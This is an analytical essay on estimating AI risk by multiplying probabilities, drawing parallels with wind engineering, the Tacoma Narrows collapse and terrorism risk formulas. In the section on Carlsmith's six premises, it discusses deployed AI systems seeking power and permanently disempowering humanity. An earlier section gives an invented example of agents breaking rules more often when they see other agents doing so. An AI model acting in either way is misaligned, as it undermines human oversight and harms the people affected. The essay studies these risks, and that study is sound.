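The network can require far fewer numbers than a list of correlations. With ten steps, it needs 21 probabilities, one for the AI model's strength and two for each step, and these determine all 45 pairwise correlations. The reduction depends on the assumption that the model's strength is the only reason the steps are related.

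Networks also make better use of evidence. Suppose a tester sees the AI model succeed at the first step. The probability that the model is strong rises from one half to five sixths, and the chance that it completes the other two steps rises from 0.13 to 0.21. A calculation that assumes independence puts that chance at 0.09 both before and after the test.

Jackson and colleagues compare the method of Murray and colleagues with a Bayesian network that some of Jackson's group proposed earlier. The network estimates the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a set threshold, which could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. It includes defences as nodes, so an analyst can see how a defence changes the result.

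The method has three main drawbacks. First, a node's table can grow exponentially with the number of its causes. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Second, experts have to supply many of these numbers with little data to guide them. Third, the arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so it cannot directly show attacks leading to better defences that then reduce attacks. Modellers can represent this feedback by adding separate nodes for each period of time, but that multiplies the number of estimates.

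Workshop participants doubted that current data justify very detailed models, which can give a false sense of accuracy. A simpler option is to add one shared cause, such as the AI model's overall capability, to the plain product and compare the result with the one that assumes independence. If the two differ by a factor of ten, modeling the dependence matters more than estimating any step probability to a third digit.

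### When the worst cases do not coincide

Wind engineers face a different form of this problem because they often multiply worst cases instead of averages. For a low building, a designer might combine the strongest wind from any direction, the smoothest ground on any side and the highest pressure that any wind angle produces. These may not occur together. The strongest wind may come across woodland, at an angle that puts less pressure on the weakest part of the roof.

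Suppose the once-in-50-years wind is equally likely to come from any of eight directions, and only one of them produces the worst pressure on a certain roof corner. The chance of both occurring in a given year is 1/50 × 1/8, or 1 in 400. An engineer who assumes the worst direction therefore designs that corner for a much rarer event than intended.

Surry, Davenport and Stathopoulos (1979), in *Wind Loads on Low-Rise Buildings*, called such worst-case loads "unduly conservative". They slightly reduced their proposed pressure coefficients for the Canadian building code, based on a joint analysis of the uncertainties in climate, terrain and pressure. Stathopoulos and Alrawashdeh give Davenport's reduction factor as 0.8, which would lower a worst-case pressure of 1,000 pascals to 800. They explain that the factor allows for considerations such as terrain roughness and wind direction.

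They cite a 2011 study by Zisis and colleagues, which found loads 17 to 28 percent lower at the foundation, as a test of the factor. Zisis and Stathopoulos (2012) describe the experiment in *Wind load transfer mechanisms on a low wood building*. They used a single-storey wooden house in New Brunswick that touched its foundation only through 27 load sensors. Forty other sensors measured the pressure on the walls and roof. The researchers fed those pressures into a detailed computer model of the house and compared the uplift it predicted with the uplift the load sensors measured. The measured peaks were at least 17 percent lower than predicted, and 28 percent lower for some wind directions.

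In the experiment, the computer model and the load sensors were responding to the same wind, from the same direction and over the same ground, so the difference between their results must come from how the house passes on the load or how the model represents it. The result doesn't confirm a 20 percent reduction, because it isn't evidence about how rarely the worst direction, terrain and pressure coincide. Zisis and Stathopoulos relate it to a separate rule in the Canadian code, which allows a 30 percent reduction when designing foundations.

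The wind speeds in the paper's worked examples also average only about 15 to 28 kilometres per hour, far below those of a design storm. A house may transmit loads differently when its joints are under severe strain.

Measurements at the same house do show that terrain and direction are related. *Cladding pressures and primary structural system forces of a wood building* (Zisis, Stathopoulos and colleagues, 2011) reports the power-law exponent, which describes how quickly wind speed increases with height. It averaged 0.36 for winds from roughly the west and 0.20 for winds from roughly the east. In Davenport's classification, 0.36 is close to the value for a city centre, while 0.20 is closer to the value for open country. A single terrain factor would therefore be wrong for at least some wind directions.

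They also found that the Canadian and American codes clearly underestimated the peak uplift on the house. Multiplying worst-case values may overstate a load, but reducing the coefficients is safe only if they are high enough to begin with.

The American code uses a similar factor of 0.85, which can be tested more directly. Duthinh and Simiu (2020) explain in *Verification of ASCE 7-16 Pressure Coefficients and Database-Assisted Design of Purlins* that the factor allows for the reduced chance that the strongest wind comes from any given direction and that the highest pressure occurs for that direction. They combined wind-tunnel pressures for one building with the speeds and directions of 999 simulated hurricanes on the Florida coast, then calculated the forces in the roof beams.

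The results ranged from 25 percent below the code's values to 21 percent above them, where the code is unsafe. When neither the results nor the code's values accounted for wind direction, the largest excess was only 10 percent. Using a single factor for every beam therefore increased the worst underestimate, while leaving other beams stronger than necessary. An AI risk analyst who corrected every product by the same amount would have a similar problem, because capability and access may be closely related in one pathway and hardly at all in another.

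Engineers can also sample realistic combinations of factors instead of multiplying worst-case values and correcting the result. In *Low Building Wind Load Variability With Application to Codes*, Ho, Surry and Davenport (1992) first placed four identical model buildings at random in a model suburb. The loads varied considerably, and a much larger neighbour reversed the usual pattern for one of the buildings. They then tested 20 combinations of building, surroundings and terrain, chosen to match how often each feature occurs.

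This method replaces several separate worst cases with a sample of whole situations. It still assumed some independence, because Ho and colleagues combined the uncertainties in wind pressure, exposure and building shape as if they were unrelated. An analyst of AI misuse could similarly sample real incidents, each with its own attacker, AI model, safeguards and victim. That would preserve the connections among these factors, but only for kinds of harm that have already happened.

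### Many copies of one system

Dependence causes less trouble when an analyst adds quantities, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Anterola and colleagues note that their cyber pathways are connected, since stolen passwords can lead to ransomware. Their total is still correct if each pathway's average is right and no loss appears twice. However, the table cannot show that a defence against password theft would also reduce ransomware.

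When losses are added together, dependence between them changes the spread of their total but not its average. This matters when many customers use copies of the same AI system. Suppose 1,000 companies each run an agent that has a 1 percent chance per year of destroying $1 million of data. The expected harm is $10 million a year, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are independent, about ten companies suffer a loss in a typical year, and more than 20 suffer one less than once in 500 years. If every agent has the same fault and they all fail together, each year has a 99 percent chance of no loss and a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion loss.

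Even weak dependence has a large effect. For n copies that each fail with probability p, where ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With 1,000 copies and a 1 percent failure rate, the standard deviation is 3.1 failures if the copies fail independently. A correlation of 0.01 between their failures raises it to 10.4. The variance formula multiplies the correlation by one less than the number of copies, so a correlation too small to notice in a test of a few agents can dominate the risk of a large deployment.

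Expected harm is therefore a poor way to compare two deployments' risk of catastrophe. A limit on average yearly losses would treat the independent agents and the identical agents alike, but a limit on the chance of losing $1 billion in a year would permit the independent agents and might prohibit the identical ones.

Contagion is different from a shared fault, because one failure causes others and the average rises too. Suppose each failing agent causes half a further failure on average, and each of those does the same. Ten initial failures become

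10 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 20

If ten agents failed initially and each failure caused an average of 0.9 others, the total would approach 100. If each failure caused one or more others, failures could keep spreading until someone intervened or few agents were left to affect. An analyst who measured the failure rate by testing agents one at a time would miss all the additional failures.

Jackson and colleagues point out that scenarios with AI agents often involve several interacting agents and cascading failures. Bad behaviour could spread in the same way if agents copied one another. In an invented example, an agent breaks a rule in 2 percent of its tasks when tested alone, but in 40 percent when it can see another agent breaking the rule.

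If 30 percent of the agents in a network can see another agent breaking the rule, the overall failure rate is 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.02, or 13.4 percent, nearly seven times the rate for agents tested alone. An agent's failure rate therefore needs a reference condition, as a wind speed does, and that condition has to include how many other agents the agent can observe and what they are doing.

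## What happens when harm can come by several routes?

A multiplicative chain gives the probability of one route to harm. A plan with four steps, each of which succeeds half the time, works about 6 percent of the time. If there are ten such plans, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is 48 percent. An analyst who studied only one plan could estimate its probability correctly and still underestimate the total risk by a factor of nearly eight.

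The general formula starts from the chance that every route fails. If the routes succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The formula assumes that failures on different routes are unrelated. Without that assumption, the combined probability can lie anywhere between the largest single probability and the sum of them all. For the ten plans, it ranges from 6 percent, if they always work or fail together, to 62.5 percent, if no two ever work at once. The formula also assumes that someone tries every route. If an attacker can make only one attempt, the probability of success is that of the chosen route alone.

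### Alternatives within a step

Suppose a burglar can enter a house by the door or the window, and each works 90 percent of the time. The safe inside opens 10 percent of the time. The burglar gets in with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.99, and gets the money with probability 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.099.

An analyst might instead list "door, then safe" and "window, then safe" as separate pathways, each with a probability of 0.09. Combining them with the formula gives 0.172, which is far too high because it treats the burglar as having two independent chances at the same safe. The formula should be applied within the step that has alternatives, and it works for whole pathways only if they share no uncertain step. Whether a step has alternatives also matters for defence. Cutting the door's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 barely helps, because the burglar can still use the window, but a better safe protects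 against both ways in.

Anterola and colleagues use the formula inside steps in both of their misuse models. In the cyber model, an attacker can enter a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw:

P(entry) = 1 − (1 − P(deception works)) × (1 − P(exploit works))

If an attacker has two independent routes into a system, with invented success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the chance that at least one works is 0.44. The cyber range fixes the entry route to make results comparable, so its completion rates don't reflect an attacker's choice of route.

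In the biological model, two of the six stages can each be completed by any one of several methods. If a stage has three methods that each work 5 percent of the time, independently, it succeeds about 14 percent of the time. An analyst who enters 5 percent for that stage gets a final estimate just over a third of what it should be.

This weakens the common reassurance that one very hard step protects against the whole plan. A hard step does so only if the attacker has no way around it. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how many usable substitutes these stages have, and that the number plausibly depends on the attacker's skill.

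### Two kinds of storm

Wind engineers had the same problem with their weather records, which mixed two causes of strong wind. Davenport's chain assumes large, steady storms, in which the wind strengthens with height through a layer one to three kilometres deep. Solari's *Thunderstorm Downbursts and Wind Loading of Structures* describes the other cause, the downburst, in which cold air falls from a thunderstorm and spreads out when it hits the ground. The wind is therefore strongest 50 to 100 metres above the ground and weaker higher up. In one set of radar measurements, the wind took an average of five minutes to reach its peak. Both its average speed and the strength of its gusts change as the storm passes.

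An hourly average is a poor summary of such an event. Suppose the wind blows at 10 metres per second for 55 minutes and at 30 for the other five. The hourly mean is 11.7. Multiplying it by 1.53, the usual ratio of a three-second gust to the hourly mean over open country, gives an estimated peak of about 18 metres per second. But the wind reached 30, which exerts nearly three times as much pressure.

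In the 1970s, Gomes and Vickery separated thunderstorm winds from other winds in Australian records. An earlier study there had attributed as many as half of the maximum winds to thunderstorms. They fitted an extreme-value curve to each type and then combined the two, treating the types as independent:

P(year's strongest wind is below V) = P(large storms stay below V) × P(thunderstorms stay below V)

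This is the formula for alternative routes, written in terms of the chance that the wind does not exceed V. If each type of wind has a 1-in-50 chance of exceeding some speed in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98², or 0.0396. The 50-year wind of either type is therefore about a 25-year wind for the building, which has to withstand both.

Usually one type of storm matters more at some wind speeds than at others. The table uses Davenport's example site, where the most common yearly maximum is 80 mph and the spread is 8 mph. The thunderstorm figures are invented, with a most common yearly maximum of 60 mph and a spread of 13 mph.

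| Wind speed | Large storms alone | Thunderstorms alone | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 mph | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 19 years | 1 in 7 years |
| 111 mph | 1 in 49 years | 1 in 51 years | 1 in 25 years |
| 140 mph | 1 in 1,800 years | 1 in 470 years | 1 in 370 years |

Thunderstorms cause a minority of 98 mph winds but most 140 mph winds. An engineer with records only of large storms would therefore think 140 mph winds are five times rarer than they are. Including thunderstorms raises the 50-year design wind from 111 to 118 mph, which increases the pressure by 13 percent. Solari reports that engineers widely believe thunderstorm downbursts often determine design winds with return periods above 10 to 20 years.

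Losses from AI misuse could follow the same pattern, with common fraud causing most of the small losses and a much rarer kind of attack causing the largest. A curve fitted to past yearly losses would then mostly describe fraud, so extending it to extreme losses would be a mistake.

Combining the two probabilities corrects only the wind climate, the first link of the chain. The later links still describe large storms. Solari gives several reasons why engineers lack an agreed model for downbursts. Some storms in temperate regions have properties of both large storms and downbursts, and are hard to classify. Downbursts are small and brief, so measurements are scarce, and most weather stations record data in a form suited to large storms.

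It is also unclear whether a sudden gust pushes harder than a steady wind of the same speed. In a 1966 experiment, the drag coefficient rose about 25 percent above its steady value as the flow accelerated. More recent tests with a slower and more realistic rise found no such increase, but they covered few shapes. Solari's group was working towards two separate load calculations, one for large storms and one for thunderstorms, each with its own safety factors. Someone analysing AI risk may likewise need a separate chain for each route, because a release condition or a defence that works against one route may do little against another.

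### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of AI catastrophe risk made by multiplying probabilities is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered one way that AI could destroy humanity's long-term potential by 2070. It involves systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that model the world well enough to represent what gaining power would achieve. Carlsmith gave each premise in this scenario a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

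| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
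| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5 percent. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 percent, but gave no new figures for the separate premises.

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. None of the six premises needs an extreme value to produce that range, since setting each to 46 percent gives an answer of about 1 percent and setting each to 86 percent gives about 40 percent. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the argument in the Alignment Newsletter, entered his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3 percent, which he later thought should be nearer 4.

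Updating one figure in such an estimate means reconsidering the others. Someone who now regards the first premise as settled could set it to 100 percent, which raises the product to 7.9 percent. But Carlsmith chose the other figures for systems that might arrive at any time before 2070. When he explained the 40 percent for the third premise, he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on safety. If the systems arrive early, there is less time for that, so the 40 percent should probably rise too.

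### The multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith discussed an objection to such estimates that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had raised in 2016. Yudkowsky used the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing many stages that an outcome must pass through, multiplying their probabilities and arriving at a small number. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each, for a product of 1.6 percent. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74 percent, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

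One of the three errors Yudkowsky identified behind such estimates is failing to condition on the earlier stages. A forecaster has to imagine the last stage in a world where Trump has already won several unexpected victories, and people find it hard to revise their beliefs enough for a surprise that hasn't happened. Another error is overlooking other ways of reaching the outcome, though he did not think this mattered much in Silver's case.

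The remaining error is a preference for middling probabilities. If each of six stages has a 95 percent chance, the outcome has a 74 percent chance, but a cautious forecaster who enters 80 percent for each stage gets 26 percent. Yudkowsky thought people who had read about overconfidence were most prone to this error, because they hesitate to write down 95 percent even when it is correct. He advised against using the method at all.

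One failed forecast is weak evidence for that advice, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. Jeff Kaufman also objected, after Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out alternative paths because he thought one path was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. In the same discussion, a commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

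Carlsmith accepted that these biases could affect his estimate. As a partial check, he restated the argument with fewer premises, and also in terms of things going well, and kept his probabilities consistent across the versions. But as he pointed out, a short list of premises or a direct guess at the conclusion can hide conditions that the outcome depends on, so the possible biases in his method do not show that either alternative is better.

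A product also sets a valid upper limit on the probability of the scenario it describes. Carlsmith's scenario cannot be more likely than any of its six factors, or than any figure in the last column of the table. A reader who accepts his first three figures has to put the scenario's probability at 21 percent or less, whatever the other three are.

That limit doesn't apply to AI catastrophe in general. Carlsmith called his figure a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident or build one out of scientific curiosity. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. His figure also excludes catastrophes in which AI doesn't seek power, such as when it empowers the wrong people.

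### One route or many?

*Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021) gives a much higher estimate. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assigned 85, 95 and 95 percent to the three premises in Carlsmith's shorter version of the argument, for a product of 77 percent. He suspected that even this was too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because catastrophe could happen in ways that did not quite satisfy the premises. When Carlsmith asked for examples, Soares mostly had accidental deployment in mind.

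Soares's estimate of 77 percent is about 15 times Carlsmith's original 5 percent, but Soares also got his figure by multiplying. They therefore disagree mainly about the factors, particularly how soon the systems will arrive and how hard it will be to make them safe. Adding independent routes alone would raise Carlsmith's 5 percent to 77 percent only if those routes had a combined probability of 76 percent.

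In a July 2022 post, Soares argued more directly for many routes, describing several conditions, any one of which could cause catastrophe, so humanity would have to avoid them all. The EA Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts this with Carlsmith's six conditions, which must all hold for catastrophe to occur. If there were ten independent dangers, each with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe, the chance of escaping all ten would be about 11 percent.

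Survival now requires avoiding every danger, so Yudkowsky's warning about outcomes with many stages applies in reverse, and listing more dangers can inflate the estimated risk. Suppose each of ten independent dangers has a 0.5 percent chance of causing catastrophe, for a total of about 5 percent. An analyst who is reluctant to enter less than 5 percent for any serious danger would enter 5 percent for each and get a total of about 40 percent.

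The analyst must therefore check whether the harm could still happen without each item. If it couldn't, the item is a required step, and its conditional probability belongs in the product. If the item could cause the harm by itself, it is a separate route. Carlsmith's premises fall between the two, because he knew that catastrophe could happen without them but wrote that he would be much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if one or more proved false.

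### Missing and overlapping pathways

Engineers use a fault tree to show required steps and alternatives together. They start from an accident and work backwards, joining failures with "and" where all are necessary and with "or" where any one is enough. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of fault trees to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. Windows on Theory's 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* similarly starts from a hypothetical outcome, in which the transition to AI with general, human-like abilities has gone very badly in the next decade or so, and considers what scenarios could have led there.

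A fault tree can include only the failures someone has thought of. Jackson and colleagues note that engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor fails, but that general-purpose AI systems can fail in ways that are hard to list in advance. AI risk modellers therefore select a few scenarios, such as the nine in the SaferAI cyber study. If the chosen scenarios cover only part of the risk, their total understates it. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds.

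A lower bound on expected harm can show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe. Suppose the listed pathways add up to $10 billion of expected harm a year. If those estimates are right, the system exceeds a limit of $8 billion, however many pathways are missing, but it may or may not meet a limit of $15 billion. Jackson and colleagues say lower bounds are still useful for finding the largest known pathways and comparing ways to reduce them, but they know of no objective test for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, and it is harder to judge for loss of control, which has no historical precedents.

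A more systematic search can reduce the gap. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors work through categories of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can act on and the areas of life it could affect. The assessors trace pathways forwards from the system and backwards from possible harm, which may reveal routes that a list of familiar attacks would miss.

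Two teams working separately could also estimate how many pathways they have missed. If each lists 20 pathways and 10 appear on both lists, each team has found half of the other's pathways, which suggests that each list covers about half of the total. The total would then be about 40, of which the teams have found 30. The estimate will be too low if both teams have read the same papers and thought of the same scenarios. It also doesn't measure how much harm each pathway could do, and one of the ten missing pathways could be worse than all the others combined.

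Overlapping pathways can instead make the total too high. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, has many overlapping entries, so an analyst who gave each entry an expected harm and added them up would count some harm more than once. The same can happen in a cyber model if criminals break into a supplier and use that access to hold its customers to ransom. Suppose attacks through suppliers cause $6 billion of harm a year and ransomware causes $10 billion, with $2 billion included in both figures. Adding them gives $16 billion, but the correct total is $14 billion. A total that includes overlaps may not be a lower bound, because the double counting may exceed the harm left out.

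Anterola and colleagues add up their ten cyber pathways as if they were separate, but propose an attack tree for a more mature version. The analyst would follow each sequence to its final outcome, multiply the probability of that outcome by its harm, and add the results:

expected harm = sum over final outcomes of P(outcome) × harm from that outcome

In the supplier example, "supplier breached, customers held to ransom" would be one outcome and "ransomware without a supplier breach" another. The outcomes have to be mutually exclusive so that the $2 billion is counted only once.

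## What happens when attackers, defenders and structures react?

Davenport's chain runs in one direction, from the wind to the structure, and assumes that the structure's movement doesn't change the wind's force on it. This is nearly true for a stiff building, but a long, light bridge deck can twist far enough to change the force, and the new force can twist it further. People react too. A burglar who finds a new lock on the door may try the window. In both cases, a factor that the analyst treated as fixed depends on the result of a later step in the calculation.

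### Flutter at Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November. Its designers had allowed for winds of 120 mph, according to Structure magazine, but it failed in a wind of about 42 mph, so the steady pressure that morning was about an eighth of the pressure at the design speed.

The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had bounced up and down in the wind since its construction, and engineers had concluded that this motion was self-limiting. A few minutes after ten on the morning of the collapse, the deck suddenly began to twist instead. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) reports that an engineer with a stopwatch timed one full oscillation every five seconds. A 600-foot section of roadway fell at 11:02, and most of the remaining centre span followed about six minutes later.

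The twisting doesn't fit resonance, the effect that Davenport calculated for his lamp standard, although many textbooks blamed it. According to a calculation in Structure magazine, the deck shed swirls of air at regular intervals of about a second, five times too fast to match the twisting. Resonance would also have faded at higher wind speeds, whereas Olson and colleagues describe an amplification that keeps rising as the wind strengthens.

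Most engineers now attribute the twisting to flutter, in which a structure's motion changes the air flow so that the wind adds energy to the motion. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge* gives a simple equation for the angle of the deck, θ:

θ″ + (b − a) θ′ + ω² θ = 0

Here θ′ is the speed of the twisting, θ″ is its acceleration and ω sets the natural frequency. The bridge's own damping is b, and a is the amount that the wind takes away from it. In a light wind a is negative, so the wind steadies the bridge. As the wind strengthens, a rises until it equals b at a critical speed. Above that speed the net damping, b − a, is negative, and the twists grow in proportion to

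e^(kt), where k = (a − b) / 2

and t is time. If each twist were 1 percent larger than the last, at 12 twists a minute, the motion would be 3.3 times as large after ten minutes and 36 times as large after half an hour. Other forces slow the growth once the movements are large, but the deck still reached an angle of about 45 degrees.

A larger gust factor cannot describe this. In Davenport's method, the resonant part of the variance is inversely proportional to the damping, so halving the damping doubles that part. As the net damping approaches zero, the calculated variance grows without limit, and below zero it becomes negative, which is meaningless. Above the critical speed, no single gust factor applies, because the ratio of the largest movement to the mean depends on how long the wind blows.

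Song, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, simulated the air flow and the bridge's motion together, starting with the bridge at rest. The simulated bridge first vibrated vertically and then began to twist. The twisting grew exponentially, with a frequency and wavelength close to those recorded in 1940. To make the calculation feasible, they used air far more viscous than real air, arguing that this hardly affects the forces on such a sharp-edged deck.

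The critical speed is less certain. MIT OpenCourseWare puts it at about 40 mph, while Song and colleagues cite an analysis that puts it at about half the wind speed that day. They also describe a rival explanation, in which vertical motion, once large enough, transfers energy to the twisting through the structure itself, without help from the wind. Both explanations involve a threshold, so a fixed multiplier would fail under either.

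Building codes deal with such instabilities through separate checks. For galloping, in which a structure vibrates across the wind, CEN gives the speed at which the motion starts:

onset speed = 2 × Sc × n × b / a_G

Sc is the Scruton number, which rises with the structure's mass and damping; n is the structure's natural frequency; b is its width; and a_G is a coefficient that depends on its shape. A square mast has an a_G of 1.2. If it is one metre wide, vibrates once a second and has a Scruton number of 10, galloping starts at 16.7 metres per second, or 37 mph. Doubling the damping doubles the onset speed. The engineer compares this speed with the wind speed at the site rather than multiplying the load by it.

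According to CEN, a structure is prone to flutter only if it has three features, one of which is a flat, plate-like cross-section. CEN recommends specialist advice for structures that have all three. Its standard gives no guidance on wind forces on cable-supported bridges, the type that collapsed at Tacoma.

Contagion among AI agents has a similar threshold, at which each failure causes one more on average. An analyst could check whether a system is above or below this threshold before multiplying the factors in the chain.

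### Attackers who choose the weaker target

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted methods based on a product:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

One formula for risk multiplies threat (the probability of an attack) by vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds) and consequence (the loss if it does). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argues that this formula can misdirect spending on defence. It ignores correlations between the factors, its terms are ambiguous and subjective, and the risks calculated for separate targets do not add up properly. Above all, assigning a probability to an intelligent opponent's actions leaves out how that opponent adapts. Attackers look for weakness, so when a defender changes a target's vulnerability, the threat changes too.

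An example with two ports and invented numbers shows the effect. A successful attack on either port would cost $100 million. The attacker makes one attempt a year, always at the port where success is more likely. At first the chance of success is 0.6 at port A and 0.5 at port B, so the attacker chooses A and the expected loss is $60 million a year. The defender can spend the whole budget on A or divide it between the two ports.

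| Defence | Chance of success at A | Chance of success at B | Saving if the attacker stays at A | Actual expected loss | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.50 | none | $60 million | none |
| All at port A | 0.10 | 0.50 | $50 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| Divided | 0.35 | 0.35 | $25 million | $35 million | $25 million |

If threat is fixed at its old value, the formula's estimated saving is highest when the whole budget goes to A, but that estimate is five times the actual saving. Splitting the budget actually saves more, although the formula counts no saving from protecting a port that nobody has attacked.

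Keeping the defender's plans secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, consider two attack plans, A and B, with success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. Either would kill a million people. Concentrating the defences on one plan cuts its toll to 100,000, and dividing them cuts the toll of either to 200,000. The table gives the expected deaths calculated from their figures, assuming that an attacker who learns that both plans would work chooses A.

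| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Defend against B only | Divide the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

An attacker who does no research tries B, so the best defence is to protect only against B. But an attacker who discovers that B will fail can switch to A. The best defence therefore depends on what the attacker can learn, which the formula does not include.

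Brown and Cox call the last row the lowest-risk case for the defender because the chance of an attack falls from 100 to 72 percent. But every attack in that row succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack before any defence is also 72 percent, compared with 60 percent when the attacker can learn nothing.

Records of past attacks can also mislead. In another of their invented examples, type A attacks have succeeded four times as often as type B attacks overall, so a defender would naturally protect against A, even though B succeeds more often among attackers of similar skill.

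| | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type A looks more dangerous only because elite attackers nearly always chose it. If better defences pushed everyone towards type B, and each group kept its type B success rate, the overall success rate would rise from 29 to 49 percent.

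A risk estimate can change the behaviour it describes. If an agency publishes a ranking of likely attacks, an attacker might avoid those at the top because the agency will have prepared for them. Another attacker, unsure what would work, might use the ranking to choose an attack. Published AI risk models raise similar concerns. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe favoured sharing general findings widely but detailed scenarios only with trusted bodies.

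Ezell and colleagues, whose 2010 article prompted the criticism by Brown and Cox, defended the formula, calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". Ezell later replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, which reviews more than 60 articles and reports, finds that the literature still centres on the formula's terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence.

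The counterexamples weaken the formula more as a way to divide a budget than as a way to screen out minor targets. To screen targets, an analyst can assume one attack a year at every site and multiply vulnerability by consequence. The undefended ports then score $60 million and $50 million. A warehouse where an attack would succeed 90 percent of the time but cause only $1 million in losses scores $0.9 million, so it remains a minor target whichever site the attacker chooses. This screening fails if the warehouse supplies something the ports cannot work without. Brown and Cox make the same point about electricity, where the important question is whether losing one substation could black out a region.

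### AI on both sides

In their cyber estimate, Anterola and colleagues count the extra harm from AI-assisted attackers but set the benefit of AI-assisted defence to zero. The same abilities that help a criminal find a software flaw can help a company find and repair it. They test how much this omission matters by lowering the estimated harm from common crimes such as phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, where they judge AI defences to be most mature.

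| Share of common-crime harm that AI defence prevents | Total extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |

Even if defenders prevented all of this common crime, about $18 billion would remain, far above the $1 billion benchmark. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they judged, rather than measured, where defences are mature. They call $67.9 billion an upper bound, but it is one only with respect to defence, because the figure also leaves out AI's help to existing criminals.

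A percentage offset is still a fixed factor, so it doesn't account for criminals switching to other crimes. With a 50 percent offset, AI defence prevents $24.8 billion of harm. If the criminals it stopped turned to ransomware and did a quarter as much harm there, that would add $6.2 billion and raise the total from $43.1 billion to $49.3 billion.

The number of attempts may also change. Anterola and colleagues warn that fully autonomous systems could attack at machine speed, in which case the number of attempts would depend on the AI's capabilities rather than the number of criminals.

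Some effects of AI fit a simple product. If AI makes familiar attacks cheaper and more frequent but no more effective, an analyst can raise the number of attempts and leave the chance of success unchanged.

The repair of software flaws does not fit a simple product of factors, in which twice as many discoveries would mean twice as many open flaws. AI agents can already find flaws in large numbers. Anterola and colleagues cite one system, TitanCA, that has found 203 confirmed and previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Unrepaired flaws accumulate, so their number depends on the gap between discovery and repair over time. If researchers find 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers repair 600, the backlog grows by 4,800 in a year. If discoveries double while repairs stay the same, it grows by 16,800, which is 3.5 times as fast.

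Criminals may also switch between AI models, which a release multiplier for a single model does not capture. Suppose a public model adds $100 million of harm a year and restricting it to vetted users cuts this to $1 million. The multiplier implies a saving of $99 million. But if the excluded criminals move to a downloadable model and do 70 percent as much harm with it, the actual saving is about $30 million.

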